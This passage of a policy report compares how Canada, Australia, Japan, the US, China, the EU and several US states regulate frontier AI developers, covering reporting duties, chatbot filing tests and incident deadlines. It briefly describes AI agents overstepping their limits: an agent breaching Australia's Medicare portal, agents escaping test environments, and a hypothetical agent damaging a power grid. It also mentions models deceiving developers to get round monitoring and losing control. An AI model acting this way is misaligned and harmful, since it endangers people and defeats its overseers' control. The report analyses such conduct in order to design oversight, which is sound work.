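Canada and Australia both came to rely on guidance after proposing binding rules. The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a bill that would also have reformed privacy law. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks, with fines for the most serious offences of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

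Ministers left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so neither companies nor the public could tell what the bill would cover. Critics also objected that its enforcer would report to the minister in charge of promoting the AI industry. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that listed the high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose systems. The committee was still examining the bill when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, so it lapsed, along with the privacy reforms, which had wider support.

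That left a voluntary code from September 2023 for developers and managers of advanced generative AI systems. Its signatories promise, among other things, to assess risks before release and to test their systems against misuse. The government had meant the code as a temporary measure until the law took effect, which never happened. The online safety and privacy bills promised in the 2026 strategy could protect people from some of the harms that chatbots cause, but would not by themselves require developers to test frontier models.

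### Australia's guardrails and the Medicare breach

Australia's proposal didn't get as far as Canada's, but it was clearer about advanced AI. In September 2024 the government consulted on ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including risk management, testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions. It proposed to treat the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk automatically, because nobody could foresee all their uses. At the same time, it published a voluntary standard with nearly the same ten items so that companies could start early.

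The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended in August 2025 that ministers pause the mandatory guardrails until they had checked existing laws for gaps. In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that set the mandatory guardrails aside and relied on existing laws and regulators. The government also promised about A$30 million for an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise on gaps in the law. By then a simpler document, Guidance for AI Adoption, had reduced the voluntary standard to six practices.

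In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Prime Minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules.

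Australian guidance could hardly have prevented the breach, because it advises organisations that adopt AI, and Medicare had not adopted this agent. The guardrails might not have prevented it either. They would have required OpenAI to manage risks and test its models, if Australia could enforce them against an American company, but a developer can test a model carefully and still lose control of an agent. The three-month silence would have been easier to avoid. Australian law already requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal data they hold, but they can report only the breaches they notice. Requiring developers to report what their own agents have done would fill this gap and add little work for a careful developer.

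### Whether companies follow voluntary guidance

The case for guidance depends on companies following it, and there is little evidence that they do. The Responsible AI Index 2024, a survey of more than 400 executives for Australia's National AI Centre, found that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% were. The businesses surveyed had adopted an average of 12 of the 38 practices in the survey. Executives were describing their own companies, so actual adoption may be lower.

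Large developers did better on promises they had made themselves, but not consistently. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked the public record of 16 companies that made safety promises to the American government in 2023 or 2024. On average, the companies scored a little over half of the available points overall and 17% on protecting their models' parameters from theft. The method counts only what a company has disclosed, so it may underrate companies that keep their security measures secret, and outsiders cannot tell which companies those are.

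The Australian survey suggests that many ordinary businesses want to use AI responsibly but overestimate how well they are doing. Detailed guidance and free testing tools should help them, while fines might mostly punish ignorance. The case for guidance over fines is much weaker for leading developers, which have their own safety researchers and understand the risks better than the government does. If they leave out a safeguard, it is more likely because of cost and competition, which more guidance will not change.

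Guidance also does little for people AI has already harmed. Prabhakar and colleagues note that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a law does but creates no penalty for ignoring it. Victims usually have to find an older law that happens to fit. If someone clones a Japanese actor's voice, for example, the actor has to rely on general tort law. The Cabinet Office plans to publish guidelines on how that law applies to voices and to consider whether it needs changing. It also promises more advice services for people harmed by AI.

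### Japan's turn towards penalties

Japan had gone furthest in building a legal system around voluntary cooperation, but in late 2026 it began to change that system. A government working group reported that some companies had not cooperated with studies under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The group did not name the companies or say how many there were. If Japan could not get answers from them under a law that says they "must cooperate", a voluntary code is unlikely to do better in other countries.

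In its outline of 18 November, the group keeps guidance and existing law for most AI and rejects a general law on all AI risks. It proposes binding duties only for providers of AI that could play a central part in serious harm, such as a cyberattack or terrorism with chemical or biological weapons. These providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The rules would cover foreign services used above a certain level in Japan, but might exclude specialised systems that carry little risk. The group was wary of placing the same duties on companies that only build someone else's model into their products.

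Penalties would be indirect. If a provider's safeguards against cyberattacks were weak, the government could ask for information, recommend improvements and, if necessary, order them. The provider would face a penalty only for failing to report or for disobeying the order, not for the weak safeguards themselves. South Korea treats frontier safety duties similarly.

Companies disagreed in their comments to the working group about how far it should go. Anthropic's Japanese branch called developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules for frontier developers under government supervision. Google asked Japan to avoid duties that apply before a product's release, and to limit incident reports mainly to cases that had caused serious harm in the country. Such a narrow reporting duty would leave out near misses, such as an agent that escapes a test but does no damage, even though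 these may give the earliest warning of a dangerous model.

On 27 November the Japanese government's AI strategy panel presented an outline of a bill that would introduce penalties and require measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to parliament. The working group had not yet decided how capable a model must be for the rules to apply, or how large the penalties should be. If the penalties are as small as South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000, a large developer could find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

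## Regulating where the leading developers are based: the United States and China

The leading AI developers are based in the United States and China, so those governments can summon a chief executive or stop a release, and their requirements affect models used around the world. Japan's planned penalties, by contrast, would have to reach companies whose offices, engineers and computers are mostly abroad. Neither the United States nor China has a comprehensive national AI law. American federal policy has come mostly from presidents, while China's binding rules come mostly from its internet regulator and cover services for the public.

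### Biden's reporting duty

The federal government's broadest demand on frontier developers came in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence. Under section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), companies that were developing the largest models, or intended to, had to tell the government about:

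- their training plans and how they protected training runs from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm, including tests for help with biological weapons and for self-replication.

For most models, the reporting duty began at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California later adopted. Owners of computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power if its theoretical peak exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre. A cluster running at half that speed would take 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations, so officials would have known of any single site that could train a covered model in about three weeks.

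Biden had not required companies to get approval before releasing a model, so a company could report alarming results and release it anyway. But the US government would at least have had those results, which British ministers still cannot require companies to disclose.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. On 23 January he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed officials to identify any agency actions under Biden's order that might obstruct American dominance in AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind them where the law allowed. It also gave the President's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

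### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the advisers' plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. Its main theme is winning a race, and it treats regulation mostly as an obstacle. It directs the White House budget office to work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. Officials are to review the investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, opened under Biden, and drop legal theories that unduly burden AI innovation. Agencies with AI-related funding are to consider how heavily a state regulates AI before they fund projects there. The plan also says that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws".

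The plan's chapter on security focuses more on risk. It accepts that the most powerful systems may soon create new dangers in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, is to evaluate frontier models for these dangers "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It is also to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in the AI of adversaries such as China. The advisers argue that because American models are ahead, hostile countries are likely to have models with the same dangers in the near future.

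This is a good reason to test, but not a reason to make testing depend on the developer's consent. The next page of the plan is stricter about biology. Every institution that receives federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on "voluntary attestation". The plan would therefore require checks on a university laboratory that orders DNA, but not on the developer of a model that could help design a pathogen.

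### The order against state laws

Meanwhile, states had begun to write their own AI laws, including the frontier laws in California and New York. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A later attempt to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill also failed after opposition from both parties, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

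Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order directs several agencies to influence the states indirectly.

| Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
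| Commerce Secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Secretary | Deny states on the list part of the remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allows | 90 days |
| FTC chair | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | 90 days |
| Federal Communications Commission chair | Begin deciding whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that overrides state ones | 90 days after the list |
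| All agencies | Decide whether they can withhold discretionary grants from states that pass or enforce such laws | None given |

Trump's example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he says may force models to produce false results. If the Commerce Secretary put that law on the list, Colorado could lose broadband money, and the task force could ask a federal court to strike the law down for regulating business outside the state. For the FTC's approach to work, a judge would have to accept the more unusual argument that a company deceives its customers when it adjusts its model to avoid discriminating. The law would stay in force until a court, Congress or Colorado's legislature acted, so a company that ignored it before then would be taking a risk.

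The order could still deter states from passing AI laws. A small state with a large broadband grant might decide that an AI bill is not worth risking the grant, and no court would rule on that decision.

### What the White House asked Congress to do

Trump had also told his advisers to draft recommendations for a federal law. They published these in March as the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that the White House document binds neither Congress nor federal agencies.

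Under the proposal, states could no longer regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". They could not penalise a developer for someone else's illegal use of its model, or unduly burden the use of AI for things that are legal without it. They would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and could still control where data centres go and set rules for their own use of AI. A state could still prosecute a fraudster who used a chatbot, but probably could not make the chatbot's developer publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

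The White House wants no new federal rulemaking body for AI. Existing regulators would oversee AI in their own sectors using industry-led standards, much as in Britain. The White House makes one recommendation on frontier models: national security agencies should have enough technical skill to understand what the models can do and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. The document proposes no safety duty for those developers. If Congress enacted exactly what the White House asked for, the states' authority over frontier development would end without passing to a federal regulator.

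The case for a single standard is strong. A developer usually offers the same model in all 50 states, and start-ups can least afford 50 sets of legal advice. These are reasons to replace state duties with federal ones, but the framework mostly removes state duties without replacing them.

### Pre-emption in Congress in late 2026

Several members of Congress have proposed the missing duties. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its co-sponsors. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, depending on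 the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

By September some senators wanted to go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws. In one of two other bipartisan proposals, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. In the other, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order a shutdown.

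None of these had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would give China the lead. Senate Republican leader John Thune was still working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, opposed pre-emption if the federal standard was too weak.

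Republicans who want to override state laws therefore need to offer something that Democrats consider a real standard. The three-year limit in the Obernolte–Trahan proposal looks like the most promising compromise, because states would recover their powers without another vote in Congress. Under a permanent override, they would depend on Congress to fix a federal law that had failed.

Democrats won the November midterm elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state rules to remain a patchwork but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Bills that have not passed by January lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

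### China's plans of 2017 and 2025

China's national strategy dates from July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. China was to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set a timetable for regulation, which was unusual for such an early strategy. China was to have its first AI laws and be able to assess and control AI safety by 2025, and to have a more complete legal system by 2030.

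In August 2025 the State Council followed it with the AI Plus initiative, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, including in factories, laboratories, schools and public services. Its target is for more than 70% of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A short passage on safety mentions opaque models, invented answers and discrimination, and calls for better monitoring.

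Like the American Action Plan, AI Plus is mainly a programme for growth. It translates more easily into pressure on officials because Chinese ministries and provinces usually write their own plans to meet a State Council target. The same officials are supposed to encourage companies to use AI and watch for its dangers, but only AI use has a percentage target.

### A chatbot on its way to the Chinese public

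The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issues most of the rules that bind Chinese AI companies, often jointly with other ministries. Its rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered text, voices, images and video, took effect in January 2023. The Interim Measures for generative services followed that August, and detailed labelling rules in September 2025.

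Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot.

**Security assessment.** The Interim Measures require a security assessment if a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly enough to include a general chatbot. A company must examine both its training data and its chatbot's answers. A technical document of February 2024 set the passing thresholds, and a national standard with similar tests replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, staff had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. The company also needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which ranged from inciting people against the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy.

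The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should not answer, so in a sample of 300 it may answer no more than 15. It may also refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions that it *should* answer, some about Chinese politics, history and culture. Without this second limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive.

**Filing.** The company sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, with information about its training data, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials try the chatbot themselves and may ask for changes before the file goes to the CAC in Beijing. Despite its name, filing works much like a licence in practice, because the company needs a filing number before it can safely launch and officials can withhold one. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's filed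 model can usually complete a shorter registration with the provincial office instead.

**Labelling.** Once the chatbot is running, the provider must visibly label its content as AI-generated. Image files must also contain hidden data that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check uploaded images for this data and warn viewers when they find it. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's own labelling duties and keep a record for at least six months.

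If the chatbot later produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

A Chinese company with a popular chatbot must therefore do far more before launch than federal law requires of an American one, but almost all of the work concerns what the chatbot says. Under the 2024 document, developers should also pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these risks. A model could get full marks on the question bank and still be able to break out of its developer's test environment.

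### The Cybersecurity Law and the unwritten AI law

China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Under the article, the state supports AI research, training data and computing power, and will improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. These tasks fall to the government, so the article gives the Hangzhou company no new duties. Other amendments passed at the same time matter more to the company because they raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

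The State Council put a general AI law on its list of planned legislation in 2023 and 2024 but left it off in 2025, the 2017 plan's target year for the first AI laws. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If the standards do cover the whole life cycle, they would apply to training and internal use, which the rules for public services leave out.

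### Loss of control in official Chinese texts

Chinese officials have been writing about extreme risks for longer than one would guess from the filing tests. In September 2024, a standards committee under the CAC published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed among future risks AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, put more emphasis on loss of control, weapons and the misuse of open-weight models. Companies do not have to follow either version. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

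The language became stronger in November 2026, when Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay described frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints and warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

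An essay in a Party journal is not a regulation, and some of this language may be meant for foreign readers, since China also wants to shape international rules. Still, the essay makes the subject safer for Chinese officials and researchers to raise, and it appeared in the same month as the planning agency's promise. The best evidence that the government is serious would be a requirement that models pass a test for dangerous capabilities during the filing process, or that developers report when a model escapes its test environment.

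The United States, by contrast, does more to control advanced AI than its president's public statements suggest. Trump publicly dismisses the dangers of advanced AI, but his administration tests frontier models and in June 2026 used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of them.

### What each government can do quickly

American presidents can issue an executive order within a day, but their successors can rescind it just as fast, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025. Companies then operated under neither Biden's order nor a similar replacement until June 2026, when Trump issued an order on frontier models. The Congressional Research Service notes that it contains some tasks similar to those in Biden's order.

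The CAC is nearly as quick, and its rules last longer. It published a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023 and had the final version in force by 15 August. The draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After hearing from companies, the CAC required only effective measures to improve accuracy. Both countries have been slow to pass a general AI statute. China has missed its own target for passing one, and Congress has not yet agreed on one.

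### What outsiders cannot see

The CAC publishes the names of services that have completed filing, but not their test results, how many applicants failed or why. Researchers outside the government therefore cannot tell whether filing has made Chinese chatbots safer, or only more careful about politics.

Much of the American government's testing is also hidden from the public, because it depends on agreements between officials and companies. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was doing some of it "informally", and wanted a firmer process. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to be responsible for AI safety, because the public could follow its work more easily than that of the national security agencies. Americans can still learn about a failure through state disclosure rules, lawsuits, congressional hearings and leaks to the press, among other ways. In China, a developer and its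 regulator could keep an accident secret for much longer.

### "Market-led" and "state-led"

Commentators often call the American approach to technology market-led and the Chinese one state-led, labels that fit some stages of an AI model's life much better than others. The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularized a version of this contrast in *Digital Empires* (2023), with the EU as a third, rights-driven approach.

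| Stage | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Compulsory reports from 2023 to January 2025, none since | No reporting duty under the generative AI rules |
| Internal use | No general safety duty | Outside the generative AI rules |
| Public launch | Voluntary testing, with export controls in reserve | Security assessment and filing for public chatbots |
| Content | Existing laws, such as those against fraud | Political and other content rules; compulsory labels |

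The Chinese state takes the lead when a chatbot is released to the public, but private companies choose what to train. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund and made its model weights freely available. In 2024, an American developer planning a very large training run had to notify its government, while China's generative AI rules placed no such duty on Chinese developers.

The US government intervenes often in AI, mostly through purchasing, funding and national security powers. "Market-led" is accurate about the lack of federal safety duties since 2025, and under the Action Plan developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. But under the same plan, the government may buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The administration also threatens states' broadband money and can force a company to withdraw its best models. Companies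 find it hard to predict when the government will intervene, and a published duty would give them more warning.

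## Setting duties for developers of the most capable models

The EU and three American states have written duties for frontier developers into law. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, 20 AI companies also agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

| Instrument | Legal force | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The duties bind; following the Code is voluntary | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | AI Office |
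| California's SB 53 | Binding | Since 1 January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | From 1 January 2027 | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | State attorney general, with the emergency management agency |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Since May 2024 | Nobody |

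Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) confirms the starting date of California's law, which became the model for the other two. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's governor threatened to replace the whole RAISE Act with California's text or veto it. The compromise kept some of New York's own provisions, and the governor signed it in March 2026. Illinois followed in July. Dougherty (2026) reported from the signing that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

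The EU's AI Act gives developers of systemic-risk models four broadly worded duties: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out the details. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the Act and Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

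Meta and the Chinese companies still have the Act's duties for any model they put on the EU market, but they must show compliance by other means. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that, for companies that sign, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi adds that signatories can expect smaller fines.

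### Writing the safety framework

A developer's first duty is to write a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects. These include the capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company.

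The developer decides what to write under each heading. One company might add safeguards as soon as a model can help a novice make a known toxin, and another only when the model can help an expert design a new one. Both would comply with SB 53. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework, so a company that makes few commitments faces little risk of a penalty. Publication limits this problem somewhat, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

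New York requires slightly more than California. A developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while a developer in California must describe how it "approaches" each one.

The EU Code is more demanding. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, requires a developer to define tiers of risk, justify which tiers it considers acceptable and describe the safeguards for each. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. This forecast gives officials some warning of dangers that no test has yet found. The framework has to be "state-of-the-art", so a developer can't comply by keeping the promises in a weak one. The developer must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and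 at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

### Assessing and reducing the risks

The three state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

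- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Signatories of the EU Code must also consider large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. They run quick tests throughout development, for example whenever training compute reaches a set level, and carry out a full assessment before release. In the full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

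The state laws have no such loop. A large developer must summarise its assessments and their results when it releases a model, but it may release a model with alarming results unless its own framework rules that out. An early version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed too much risk, but legislators removed the ban. They also left out the shutdown capability that SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have required.

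The Seoul commitments are stricter on this point, since the companies promised to withhold models with unacceptable risks. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of the model's ability to find software flaws. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul promise, but points out that another company might have decided differently for commercial reasons. Anthropic's decision shows that a developer can hold a model back to its own disadvantage, but it is little evidence of what a less cautious developer would do.

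All three states also cover models that developers use only internally. A large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose the other schedule, but in New York officials must agree to it. Britain has no equivalent rule, which is the fourth of the ten gaps the Commons committee listed.

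### Securing the model

The state laws require frameworks to cover how developers protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, but none sets a minimum standard. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that EU signatories must set a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attackers their measures should stop, such as criminal groups and disloyal employees. An official can then judge whether the measures would stop those attackers, which is easier than judging security in general.

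### What the public and the regulator can read

Under SB 53, any frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the day it releases a model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also include summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may include this information in the "system card" that many companies already publish, so the extra work is probably small. From 2027, developers covered by Illinois's law must also provide the summaries in a machine-readable format.

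Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what they removed and why. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The EU relies more on its regulator. Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report describing the model, its risks and the safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that the report also covers outside evaluations, and that the developer must update it as risks change. California's officials receive summaries about internal use, but they know little more about released models than the public does. The EU arrangement gives better information to people who can act on it, if the AI Office has enough specialists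 to read it. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the Office's AI safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. These lists should make it clearer which companies the thresholds cover.

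### One incident and its deadlines

Suppose an American developer sells a frontier model in the EU and in all three states. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that an agent built on the model has broken into and permanently damaged the control system of a Spanish power company. The resulting power cut stopped a patient's ventilator, and the patient died. The developer has shut the agent down, so nobody else is in danger.

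| Latest date for a report | Who receives it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March | EU AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 4 March, noon | New York and Illinois | 72 hours |
| Saturday 6 March | EU AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Thursday 11 March | EU AI Office | 10 days for a death |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

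If the agent were still active in other power systems and could kill someone at any moment, all three state laws would require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, by noon on Tuesday 2 March. The EU Code also has a 15-day deadline for serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment. That deadline would apply if the patient had survived with a serious injury and there had been no breach or infrastructure damage.

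The state deadlines come from the statutes, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. CSIS gives the usual Illinois deadline as 15 days, but the enrolled Act sets it at 72 hours. The EU tiers come from CSIS's summary of the Code. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms the first two tiers and adds that the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The two-day deadline might therefore not apply to a power cut of a few hours with no lasting damage.

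The reporting deadlines start at different points too. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. According to ALLAI (2025), an EU signatory must report an infrastructure incident within two days of becoming aware, even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause.

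A developer will rarely understand an incident fully after two or three days. The EU Code allows for this by requiring a first report, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The states only allow developers to amend their reports. In this example, the developer would probably send the EU one early report and add the breach and the death to it.

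### Incidents that nobody has to report

The definition of an incident matters more than whether the deadline is three days or 15. In all three states, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore discover that criminals had copied its best model and have no duty to tell the state until someone was hurt, when it would be far too late to recover the copy. AI Frontiers lists the theft of weights among the major cybersecurity breaches that EU signatories must report.

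One part of the state definition does cover near misses. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Unless the agent had also deceived its developer in this way, the breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have been reportable under any of the three laws. A rule modelled on California's might therefore not have prevented Australian officials' three-month wait.

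A better definition would include the theft of weights and any unauthorised entry into an outside computer system, whether or not anyone was injured. This would produce more reports, but only a few companies would have to file them.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the attorney general can seek its civil penalties only from large ones. New York and Illinois copied this, so a well-funded newcomer with little revenue must report incidents but can't be fined under these laws for failing to. For large developers, the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In the other two states, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

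### Whistleblowers and records

Officials may learn that a report is false or incomplete only if an employee speaks up. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

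These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer elsewhere in the company who discovered a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protected disclosures do not include telling a journalist.

Illinois adopted similar whistleblower protections. New York dropped them from its bill, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity, and the Seoul commitments don't include any. A general whistleblower directive already applies in the EU, and the Code adds a few examples of a healthy "risk culture". The chairs who led the Code's drafting still saw gaps and asked the AI Office to open its own confidential channel for whistleblowers.

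Records let investigators check later what a developer knew. EU signatories must keep their documentation for ten years, according to CSIS. If a developer redacts anything, California requires it to keep the unredacted version for five years. In Illinois, the developer must keep each full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

### What nine frameworks have in common

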